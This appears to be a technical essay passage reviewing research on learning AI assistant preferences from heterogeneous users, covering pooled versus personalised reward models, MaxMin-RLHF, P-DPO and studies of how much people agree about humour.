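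*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which pooling votes favours the answer with the lowest average value. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preference, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones are worth 1. Yet a medium summary beats either alternative with 50.3% of the votes, so a pooled model scores it highest. The compromise is the worst single answer here, although it was the best in the three-answer example, and a developer could not tell from votes alone which situation applied.

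The ranking also depends on which alternatives the labelers see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one kind of user values answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common kind values them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average. If C makes up 2% of the answers that labelers compare, the pooled model ranks B highest. At 4%, it ranks A highest, even with unlimited data.

To see how often this could happen with real disagreements, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much groups of respondents valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. The survey options were statements about the respondents themselves, such as how likely they were to consider an electric car, so these percentages may not hold for judgements of an assistant's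 answers.

### The MaxMin-RLHF impossibility result

Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea cites this theorem but concedes that it does not apply directly to scores learned from noisy choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about preference models themselves.

In the three-answer example, users in the majority pick the technical answer over the plain one 95.3% of the time, and users in the minority do so 4.7% of the time. The pooled figure is 59.1%, which is 36 percentage points from the majority's figure and 54 from the minority's. With two groups, the pooled figure's distance from each group's figure is the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population, so the smaller group is further from the pooled figure.

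Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on how badly the pooled model's weights fit group $u$:

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the pooled model's weights, $\phi_u^*$ is the weights that would suit group $u$, and $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the population. $D$ is the largest possible size of the list of numbers that represents an answer. The distinctness $\epsilon$ is the margin by which group $u$'s choice probabilities are further from some other group's than any third group's are from that same group's. With only two groups, it is the distance between them. A second theorem sets a minimum on the reward the group loses when the developer trains an assistant on the pooled score. This minimum rises as the group becomes more distinct or smaller, and falls as the penalty for straying from the starting version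 increases.

The proof assumes Bradley–Terry choices, scores that are a weighted sum of an answer's features, unlimited data and one group that is more distinct than the rest. It also assumes that the pooled model reproduces the mixed vote shares exactly, which Shirali and colleagues show a single Bradley–Terry model generally cannot do. In the three-answer example, the votes put the technical answer 0.05 points below the medium one and the medium one 0.56 above the plain one. The technical answer should then be 0.50 above the plain one, but the votes between those two imply 0.37. The exact limit may therefore not hold in practice, but one scoring function still cannot equal two different ones. This does little to establish the size of the loss, which could be tiny if the groups differ only slightly.

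Chakraborty and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy can be large when groups have very different preferences. They had GPT-4 play two such groups of users and trained one preference model on the combined choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

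Their remedy is to sort users into groups by their choices, learn a scoring function for each group, and train one assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Protecting the minority this way can mean giving everyone a compromise. In the three-answer example, the assistant would give the medium answer, which is worth 2 to each group.

### The best target for a single assistant

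Shirali and colleagues object to this remedy because people's choices show only how much more they value one answer than another, not how much they value each one. In the three-answer example, adding 10 to the value the majority places on every answer changes none of their choices. But it makes the minority worse off than the majority whichever answer is given, so the rule of helping the worst-off now selects the plain answer. Ranking answers by their average value gives the same result as before, because the addition raises every answer's average by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Since unequal weights would need a special justification, they conclude that the unweighted average over users is the natural target for a single assistant.

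The proof covers only rules that judge an answer by its value to each group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a rule it does not cover. They measure what each group loses compared with an assistant trained for that group alone, and minimise the largest loss. Adding 10 to every value one group assigns does not change these losses. Averaging would also give more weight to a group that merely pays closer attention and so chooses more consistently, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. Shirali and colleagues describe the choice between such rules as a social and policy question.

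Even a developer who accepts the average as the target cannot learn it from anonymous choices. The two populations that each gave answer A 41% of the votes illustrate this problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that it arises under any continuous model of choice with at least two answers and two kinds of user. To learn the average, the developer needs to know something about who gave which label.

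A little information already helps. If the data show which pairs of choices came from the same person, a model can estimate how much users differ about two answers. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in worth between the answers for one user and $\bar\Delta$ its average over users. The share of votes is then approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

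where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the Bradley–Terry curve. Standard training uses only the first term. For the technical and medium answers, the average difference is −0.2 and the variance is 2.16. The first term predicts that 45.0% will choose the technical answer, and both terms together predict 47.7%, against a true figure of 48.6%. Without the correction, a pooled model takes 48.6% to mean a gap of only 0.05 points.

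Even when every kind of user labels every pair, direct preference optimization can be adapted to find the best single assistant only by discarding every pair on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three kinds of user, no method of this direct type can avoid discarding those pairs. They suggest learning a separate scoring function for each kind of user and averaging the results. A developer who can do that already has much of what is required to build personal models.

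In a test with three simulated types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one mid-length, an ordinary pooled preference model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of pairs. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. Ignoring the differences between users lowered agreement by only about four percentage points, even though their tastes were directly opposed.

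### Why one choice per person can hide the groups

If each person makes only one choice between two answers, a developer may be unable to tell from those choices which users are alike. The two-to-one split over jokes showed this, and Chidambaram and colleagues prove that adding more people does not help. For example, if half of users like exactly what the other half dislike, and to the same degree, every pair of answers splits the votes 50–50, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

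Asking people to pick one of three answers can show whether they disagree or just don't care. Suppose half of users value a technical answer at 3, a medium one at 0 and a plain one at −3, and the other half value them in reverse. Under the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, the technical and plain answers each get 47.6% of the choices and the medium one gets 4.7%. If nobody cared, each would get a third.

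Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, with an unlimited number of people, asking each person to choose once among three answers is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, that answers vary enough in those features, and that people's tastes are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. The last assumption is doubtful for real users, who write their own prompts and tend to ask about different things.

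One simulation used three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user made one choice. When users chose between two phrases, the best learned model predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of the opposed personalities' choices. When they chose among three, it predicted 58.4% for both. Models trained on plentiful data labelled with the true personalities reached 76% and 77%. A method that can find the groups in principle may therefore still find them poorly in practice.

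Three-way choices are necessary only when each person gives very little data. Many varied two-way choices by one person also reveal their taste, but Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number required grows with the number of weights in the scoring function. Eldagla and colleagues' null result may therefore mean only that they had too few choices per person to estimate so many weights.

Asking people the same question twice helps separate private taste from noise in choices, as it does in ratings. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the lasting part of disagreement can be determined from the difference between how often two people disagree about a pair and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. This assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent given their taste, so they can't be repeating a remembered answer.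 For the technical and medium answers in the first example, two random users would disagree 50% of the time, and one user asked twice would choose differently 32% of the time. If everyone were nearly indifferent, both rates would be about 50%. Saravanan and colleagues add that a forced choice can also hide people who have no preference, which a developer can detect by letting them say so.

### How much averaging costs

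The theorems prove that pooling can serve people badly, but how badly depends on how far people differ. Small changes to the three-answer example change the loss a great deal. In the original, the best single answer is worth 2.0 on average and personal answers are worth 3.0. If the minority valued the technical answer at 2 instead of 0, that answer would be worth 2.6 on average, and most of the gap would disappear. If the minority shrank to 10% with its original tastes, the technical answer would be worth 2.7 on average. The average loss would then be small, but it would fall entirely on that 10%.

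Gârbacea makes this last point in reply to the objection that pooled assistants already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority, and satisfied users have never tried a personalised assistant. These are reasons to measure satisfaction separately for different users and to compare pooled assistants with personalised ones, but they are not evidence that the hidden loss is large.

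Some measurements with real people suggest a moderate loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and trained methods to choose which coffee to serve. Under Nash learning from human feedback, which ignored group membership, the worst-served group got roughly 78% of the enjoyment that the best single choice for that group would have given (an average distortion of 1.28). A method that knew each person's groups raised this to about 93% (a distortion of 1.08). Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the loss within a group nearly vanishes when almost all its members share a favourite.

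*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used preference model on 150 pairs of answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when several answers were acceptable. Retraining the model to score two answers closer together when simulated judges disagreed about them raised the lower correlation to 0.63, so some of the shortfall came from how the model had learned the average. The test was small and relied on guesses about other people's preferences.

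Gârbacea wants tone, detail and format to adapt to each user, while accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea expects this to help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off, but that depends on the assistant recognising whom it is serving. In the three-answer example, an assistant that guesses each user's kind and gives the matching answer scores 3 points when it is right and none when it is wrong. It has to be right more than two thirds of the time to do better than one that gives everyone the medium answer.

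## The case for one model that adjusts to each user

The assistant in the three-answer example only had to tell two kinds of user apart. Real users may not fall into distinct kinds. They may notice mostly the same features in an answer, such as its detail, plainness or warmth, but differ in how much they care about each. A developer could then train one model on everyone's choices to measure these features, and learn only a few numbers for each user to represent how much each feature matters to them. This keeps the large pooled dataset without assuming that everyone prefers the same answer.

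### Shared features and personal weights

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write a user's score for an output as a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is how much of feature $k$ the output has, and the weight $w_{uk}$ is how much user $u$ values that feature. Only the weights differ between users.

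Two features, detail and plainness, are enough to reproduce every value in the three-answer example. Suppose the technical answer scores 1 for detail and 0 for plainness, the plain answer scores 0 and 1, and the medium answer scores two thirds on both. The weighted sums then match the example if the majority's weights are 3 for detail and 0 for plainness, and the minority's are 0 and 3. Someone with a weight of 1.5 on each feature would value the medium answer at 2 and the others at 1.5, so the same two features also cover a user who belongs to neither group.

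Developers rarely pick the features by hand. Training adjusts features and weights together until the sums predict the recorded choices, so a learned feature may not match any everyday word. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) tested this on simulated raters whose tastes depended on 13 properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. Thirty ranked examples were enough to adapt the model to a new simulated rater, and the model was more accurate when the features had been learned from more raters.

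Sharing features across users greatly reduces the number of weights a preference model must learn. Suppose the model represents each answer by 4,096 numbers and serves 200 users, as in Eldagla and colleagues' experiments. A separate scoring function for each user would require 819,200 weights in total. With eight shared features, the model needs 32,768 weights for the features and 1,600 for the users, and each new user adds only eight.

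Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove that the remaining error comes mainly from learning the features, which improves with more choices from all users, and from learning one person's weights, which improves only with more choices from that person. In the worst case, no method can push the resulting loss below a constant times $\sqrt{K/n}$ for a user with $n$ choices, so halving this limit takes four times as many choices. The proof of the error bound assumes that users' tastes vary in every direction the features allow, because choices cannot reveal a feature that nobody's taste depends on.

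Even perfect weights would capture only part of private taste. In the notation used earlier for ratings, it splits into

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k} (w_{ik} - \bar w_k)\,\phi_{jk} + q_{ij}$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the average person's weight on feature $k$, $\phi_{jk}$ is how far item $j$ is above average on it, and $q_{ij}$ is lasting taste that the features miss. A model can learn that someone dislikes puns if it has a feature for puns. It cannot learn that they dislike one particular joke because it reminds them of an uncle.

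Some designs, including Lee and colleagues' and *LoRe* (2025), also require the weights to be positive and add up to 1. With a single feature, such a model has to give everyone the same ranking, even if half of users like the feature and half dislike it. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on artificial users with conflicting tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two features, since one can be the reverse of the other.

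### How much to trust a few choices

Suppose a model has to estimate how much one user values wordplay. It could use the average weight in the population, which many people's data make precise but which is biased for anyone unusual. It could instead use only the user's own reactions, which avoids this bias but leaves the estimate at the mercy of noise when there are few of them. The best estimate is a compromise that statisticians call shrinkage, because it pulls the personal estimate towards the population average:

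$$\hat w_u = (1-B)\,\bar w + B\,\bar m_u, \qquad B = \frac{n}{n + \sigma_n^2/\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\bar m_u$ is the average of $n$ noisy measurements of the user's weight, $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance of one measurement, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the true weights across people. The formula assumes normal distributions and known variances.

If the variance between people is one tenth of the noise variance, $B$ is $n/(n+10)$. Personal evidence then gets a weight of 0.375 after 6 observations and 0.91 after 100. Suppose the population's average weight on wordplay is +1, while this user's reactions average −1. The estimate is +0.25 after 6 observations, so the assistant should still expect the user to like wordplay slightly, but it falls to −0.82 after 100.

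The table gives the expected squared error of each approach, as a multiple of the noise variance.

| Observations | Weight on personal evidence | Population average only | User's own data only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

With 6 observations, ignoring the user's data works better than relying on it alone, and shrinkage works better than either. Lee and colleagues note that users in the PRISM dataset average only 5.7 conversations each. A conversation contains several choices, but a choice provides less information than a direct measurement, and all of a user's weights have to be estimated from the same few choices.

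Shrinkage helps only as much as people differ. If the variance between people were a thousandth of the noise variance, even 100 observations would get a weight of 0.09, and the right personal model would be almost the same as the pooled one. This could explain why Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights made no measurable difference. Their method shrinks each user's weights towards the shared ones by penalising large departures, and they found the same result at all nine penalty strengths they tried, including zero.

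Lee and colleagues report better results with a more elaborate kind of shrinkage. Their model describes each user's taste as a probability distribution, which is wide when the user's choices are few or inconsistent. It then compares this distribution with patterns common across users to set the user's weights. On a benchmark of simulated users with very diverse tastes, it predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. Four earlier personal models did worse than the pooled one. One predicted 94.4% of choices for users in its training data but only 81.1% for new users, because it had too little evidence to fit them.

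On real people's choices from PRISM, the lead over the pooled model was smaller, with 61.8% accuracy against 60.1%. It is unclear how much of this lead came from using information about the user, since the two models also differed in how they were built and trained. Removing either of two terms from the personalised model's training objective lowered its accuracy to 58.2%, below the pooled model's. Eldagla and colleagues' test isolates the benefit of personal weights better, because it changes only those weights.

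A formatting bug had earlier made personal models look far better than they were. *LoRe* reported more accurate predictions than competing methods for both familiar and new users, but Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code formatted each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer from its format, without learning anything about preferences. Correcting the format cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the preference model LoRe started from.

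### User embeddings and P-DPO

A developer can also personalise the assistant without a separate preference model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with P-DPO, an adaptation of direct preference optimization. P-DPO learns an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that represent how that user's preferences differ from the rest. The assistant processes the embedding like a few extra words at the start of the prompt, although the numbers need not correspond to any real words.

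In one version, each embedding is a shared part plus a personal offset. Another version, which suits large numbers of users, builds every embedding from a common bank of components:

$$e_u = V w_u$$

The bank $V$ holds $K$ components, and $w_u$ is the user's $K$ weights on them. Both are learned in training. Each embedding that Kirk and colleagues trained is ten tokens long, where tokens are the word fragments a language model reads. At 4,096 numbers per token, a separate embedding for each user would need 40,960 numbers. With a bank of ten components, one of the sizes Li and colleagues tried, each user needs only ten weights.

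To train the assistant, the method takes a choice in which user $u$ preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$ and computes the score gap that the assistant's own probabilities imply:

$$G_u = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The symbols mean the same as in ordinary training, and the only change is that $\pi$ now depends on the user. The P-DPO objective is to minimise

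$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\alpha \log \sigma(G_u) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(G_0)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded choices, and $G_0$ is the same gap computed with a generic embedding that stands for an unknown user. The first term trains the assistant to predict each person's choices from their own embedding. The second trains it to predict everyone's choices without knowing who made them. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

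In the three-answer example with Bradley–Terry noise, a minority user picks the plain answer over the technical one 95.3% of the time, but across all users only 40.9% of choices between the two favour the plain answer. When a minority user picks the plain answer, a perfectly trained assistant would have a loss of 0.05 with the user's own embedding and 0.89 with the generic one, for a total of 0.47 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The generic loss stays high because no single set of numbers can predict both groups' choices well. New users get the generic embedding, which is in effect a pooled assistant, until the developer has learned weights for them.

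Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries from ten labelers, replacing the labelers' real choices with artificial rules. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained assistant wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. An empty summary is the correct output under the second rule because no text is shorter, and the assistant did not copy it from the training data, which contained no empty summaries. The test shows that a single model can use the embeddings to represent opposite preferences. It also shows how training can push a real but moderate preference for brevity much too far.

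In a test on PRISM, the personalised assistants beat one trained on pooled choices in 62% to 66% of comparisons. The sample was small, with 76 comparisons for 20 users. The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which played each user based on a written profile and the user's past feedback. When Kirk and colleagues asked the users themselves, the gain over pooled training was marginal.

### Learning for groups of users

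A developer with too little data on each person can learn one scoring function for each group of similar users. Park and colleagues first learn shared features from all users. They then look for $K$ sets of weights and assign each user to the set that best predicts that user's choices. An algorithm can do this by alternating between assigning users to groups and refitting each group's weights.

The number of groups sets the balance between bias and error from scarce data. One group gives a pooled model, and one group per user gives fully personal models. Park and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss in which one term grows with the number of groups, because each group has less data, and another shrinks, because the members of each group are more alike. Users whose preferences fall between groups can still get answers that suit them less well. The user who weights detail and plainness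 equally would get either the technical or the plain answer, each worth 1.5 to them, when the medium answer is worth 2.

Small groups have the same data problem as individuals. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found this weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate scoring function for each group. They repeated an experiment in which most simulated users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up around 20% of the data.

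Their alternative builds every group's scoring weights from shared traits:

$$\theta_g = B\,w_g$$

The columns of $B$ are traits learned from everyone's choices, and $w_g$ is the mixture of traits that suits group $g$. They prove that the upper limit on a group's estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of choices. MaxMin-RLHF's limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_g}$, where $N_g$ is the number of choices from that group alone. If the constants in the two formulas were equal, the limit for a group that supplies 5% of the data would be about 4.5 times smaller than MaxMin-RLHF's.

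The improvement cannot be that large for very small groups. Other people's choices can help identify the traits, but only a group's own choices show how it mixes them. Park and colleagues' limit has a separate term for this. Sharing traits still helped in practice, and Mukherjee and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in win rate over MaxMin-RLHF across three tasks. The method produces one assistant for everybody, so it protects minorities but does not adapt to each user.

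### Learning from examples in the prompt

Most of these designs need some fitting for each new user or group. Lee and colleagues' model does not, because a trained network estimates a new user's weights directly from a few past choices. A language model could do something similar by reading a person's past choices in its prompt, along with the new pair of outputs. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts a new choice as

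$$P(\text{first output preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} a_l\, f_l^\top U f_{\text{new}}\Big)$$

Here $f_l$ is the difference in features between the two outputs in past example $l$, and $a_l$ is +1 if the person picked the first output and −1 if they picked the second. Each past choice acts as a vote on the new one, and the matrix $U$, learned from other people, determines how strongly each past pair affects the prediction for the new pair.

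The paper proves that this model stays wrong for some people however many examples it is given, because the average vote levels off as preferences get stronger. Suppose each pair differs by one unit of a single feature. The average vote is 0.46 for a person whose weight on the feature is 1, and 0.96 for a person whose weight is 4. A multiplier that converts the first person's 0.46 to the correct weight of 1 converts the second person's 0.96 to about 2.1 instead of 4. The model then predicts that the second person will pick their preferred output 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. With several features, this flattening can change which output the model ranks higher.

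Response times can fix the problem in theory, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. But the problem comes from the simplified transformer. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would recover the weights from one person's choices alone, if they were numerous and varied enough, and a larger network could in principle learn to do the same.

Full-size language models can also describe in words what they infer about a user. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one to read a user's past choices, write a description of the user and a weighted list of scoring criteria, and then score new answers by that list. To reduce noise, the model generates several lists and averages their scores with scores based on similar users. The method improved on earlier ones by 2.3% on average, and combining scores in this way added about 3%. The combination shrinks each user's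 scores towards those of similar people instead of the whole population. However, it gives the user and the similar users equal weight, whereas the earlier example suggests that the user's weight should grow with the length of their history.

Humour is a harder test. In August 2026, *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) tested whether one language model could predict another's choices in the game. Players complete a sentence with a funny card, and a judge picks the winner. Here the judge was GPT-4o rather than a person, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict which of two cards GPT-4o would pick.

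Winter and Lakhany had both models judge thousands of combinations from the family edition of the game, then kept only the 244 where each model had a stable favourite and the two favourites differed. They set aside 97 as examples and tested Claude on the other 147.

| What Claude had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| An instruction to pick the funnier card | 0.7% |
| An instruction to pick the judge's likely favourite | 19.0% |
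| The same, with the judge named as GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices on the 97 examples | 72.8% |
| Those choices and GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3% |

The first figure is near zero because Winter and Lakhany selected cases where the models disagreed. Giving the model the judge's name helped little, but giving it examples of the judge's choices helped a great deal. So examples in the prompt can be enough to move a general-purpose model well away from its own preferences.

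Claude may have done this without learning the judge's sense of humour. The two models disagreed on every example and every test question, so the rule "pick the card you find less funny" fits all the examples and would have scored about 99%. There were also only 32 response cards, each appearing about six times in the examples on average, so Claude could have learned which cards the judge liked, which would not help with a new joke. Winter and Lakhany propose repeating the test with several judges, which would show whether the predictions change with the judge.

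The judge, GPT-4o, was also unusually easy to learn from. Its choices were stable because Winter and Lakhany had discarded the unstable ones, whereas the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. It also gave a reason for every choice, and these reasons corrected 24 wrong predictions but made 10 correct ones wrong. Most users will supply far fewer than 97 choices, and few will explain why they found one joke funnier than another.

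## How far people agree about what is funny

A personal model of humour is worth building only if people's tastes in jokes differ. Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg (2022) ran the largest test of this in *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement*, which reports five studies with between 118 and 54,905 raters each. They preregistered all five, recording their plans before analysing the data. The raters were website visitors, students and paid online participants, who judged material ranging from single funny words to written jokes, memes and videos.

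### The joke, the rater and the match between them

Rosenbusch and colleagues divided the variance in funniness ratings into three parts. Differences between items are what we have called shared appeal, and differences between raters are rating habits. The remainder, which statisticians call the interaction, combines private taste and noise. The interaction accounted for the most variance, followed by raters and then items. According to Rosenbusch's summary, *Why do people laugh?*, the shares varied noticeably between words, jokes, memes and videos, but items consistently accounted for the least variance.

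The summary gives an example of how strong rating habits are. If one person gave an item a 10, the chance that another person also gave it a 10 was 11%, while the chance that the first person gave a different, randomly chosen item a 10 was 41%. Some people evidently give top marks freely. Rosenbusch therefore advises anyone telling a joke to know the audience instead of looking for the best joke in the world. A comedian can do this partly by finding people who laugh easily, but an assistant can choose only the joke, not the user, and a habit that raises every joke's rating equally doesn't affect which joke it should tell.

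For a preference model, we should therefore remove the raters' share. Let $S$, $H$ and $I$ be the shares of variance due to jokes, raters and the interaction. The ratio that matters is then

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+I}$$

Since $I$ is larger than $S$, $\rho$ is below 0.5. By the formula used earlier for photographs, even a perfect pooled model would predict fewer than 75% of a person's choices between two randomly drawn items. The true figure could be well below this limit. For example, if the shares were 10%, 30% and 60%, $\rho$ would be 0.14 and the perfect pooled model would be right 62% of the time.

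Private taste and noise can't be told apart when each person rates each joke only once. Rosenbusch's summary describes the interaction as the match between a joke and a listener's preferences, but some of it is probably noise. In a later study, Rosenbusch and Visser's *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (2023), single ratings of the same jokes several days apart correlated at only 0.49.

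The later study also allows a tighter estimate of $\rho$. Rosenbusch and Visser recruited about 5,500 people for each of two experiments, and each person rated ten jokes, half of them text and half images. They held back one rating per person and trained a model to predict it from the joke's average rating and the person's average rating of the other nine jokes. The predictions explained 33% of the variance in the first experiment and 18% in the second.

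The person's average was the more useful of the two numbers, so shared appeal can account for at most half of each figure, or about 16% and 9% of the variance. Rating habits must account for at least 21% and 14%, slightly more than the model could explain, because nine ratings are an imperfect measure of a habit. Excluding rating habits, $\rho$ is at most 16/79 in the first experiment and 9/86 in the second, or about 0.20 and 0.10. At these values, a perfect pooled model would correctly predict roughly 65% and 60% of choices between two of these jokes. These estimates are rough because each experiment used only ten jokes and a better model might have explained a little more, but they are still far below the 0.40 that Brielmann and Pelli found for the beauty of photographs.

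Rosenbusch and Visser also tried to predict the interaction. In the first experiment, questionnaires about personality, mood and attitudes to the jokes' subjects raised the explained variance only from 33% to 36%. In the second, they also asked people whether they had understood each joke and how friendly and how aggressive it seemed. With these answers, the explained variance rose from 18% to 34%. But people gave these answers after reading the jokes, so an assistant would not have them when deciding which joke to tell. Someone who has just laughed at a joke may also be more inclined to call it friendly.

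### Recognising a joke and finding it funny

People agree much more on whether something is a joke than on how funny it is. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2018), in *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, asked online volunteers to label 27,000 tweets, half of them from humorous accounts. The volunteers first said whether a tweet was meant to be humorous. Those who said yes then chose one of five emoji to show how funny they found it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 for the first question and 0.16 for the second.

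The wording of the first question made a large difference to agreement. In an earlier version of the project, the rating page did not clearly separate "not humorous" from "not funny", and alpha was only 0.37. People who dislike a joke can still agree that it is a joke if the question lets them say so.

The 0.16 slightly understates agreement for our purposes, because alpha counts rating habits as disagreement. If habits account for a share $H$ of the variance, then

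$$\rho \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-H}$$

With $H$ at 21%, as in the calculation above, $\rho$ would be about 0.2. Habits would have to account for two thirds of the variance for $\rho$ to reach 0.5. A narrow range of quality also kept the figure down, since the tweets that a majority recognised as humorous averaged only 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Among the eleven busiest annotators, who each labelled more than a thousand tweets, alpha rose to 0.63 for recognising humour and 0.26 for funniness. Practice or closer attention may have made their ratings more consistent. But three of the eleven supplied about two thirds of this group's labels, so the higher figures may mostly reflect a few people who happened to agree.

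The same gap appears in English. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describes HaHackathon, a dataset of 10,000 tweets and jokes, each rated by about 20 Americans. For 2,000 texts from a collection of jokes, fewer than 4% of the raters' labels said that the text was not meant to be humorous. Yet *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of only 0.12 for how funny the texts were, compared with 0.52 for how offensive they were. Part of the difference may come from how the questions worked. Raters could easily agree on a score of zero for a text that offended nobody, whereas anyone who didn't recognise a text as humour gave it no funniness rating.

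A machine could learn the average funniness rating of a tweet. Even if agreement between single raters is only 0.12, the average of 20 raters has a reliability of about 0.73. Castro and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding from their low alpha that a machine could not assign a tweet a single funniness value.

Ritchie, Munro and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating humorous properties of texts*, identified more exactly where people disagree. They gave each of 16 short stories four possible endings: the correct punchline, an absurd action, an irrelevant remark and a sensible continuation. In one story, a man rescues a girl who has fallen from a ship, and her father offers him half his fortune. In the punchline, the man replies that he only wants to know who pushed him. Eighty students each judged 16 of the resulting texts.

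The students recognised the jokes as jokes 96% of the time. They were almost unanimous that the 48 texts without a punchline were not funny. Each of these texts got a low rating from most students, and the majority was statistically significant for all but two. Leaving out the middle of the scale, ratings of the jokes split almost evenly between high and low, and only one of the 16 jokes had a significant majority either way.

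The test was too weak for this last result to show that the jokes lacked shared appeal. Some of the texts received 14 high or low ratings, and with that many, a joke that 70% of people like would produce a significant majority only about one time in six. The contrast with the other endings is better evidence, because the texts with those endings produced clear majorities from equally small groups.

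People can even fail to tell whether something is a joke. In another experiment by Ritchie and colleagues, children aged 8 to 11 judged short riddles from joke books, riddles written by a computer program, and serious items such as "What kind of yellow fruit can you eat? A banana." The children called 61% of the joke-book riddles jokes, but also 48% of the serious items. The format may have confused them, since every item was a question with a short answer, like a riddle.

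### Why some datasets look more harmonious

Several studies report much higher agreement about humour. Toplyn and Amir (2026), in *JEST*, built a set of 80 short texts for testing whether AI systems can judge funniness. Seven professional joke writers rated the texts from 0 to 3, and Toplyn and Amir kept the three whose ratings were spread most evenly over the scale. The intraclass correlation for these three was 0.87, but it describes the average of the panel. To find the figure for a single rater, we can reverse the formula for the reliability of an average:

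$$\rho = \frac{\rho_k}{k-(k-1)\rho_k}$$

With $\rho_k$ at 0.87 and $k$ at 3, the reliability of one writer is 0.69. The average of all seven writers had a reliability of 0.82, which corresponds to 0.39 for one writer. Choosing three of the seven writers raised the reliability of the average by only 0.05, but it raised the reliability of one writer by about three quarters. Alpha rose by a similar proportion, from 0.40 to 0.68.

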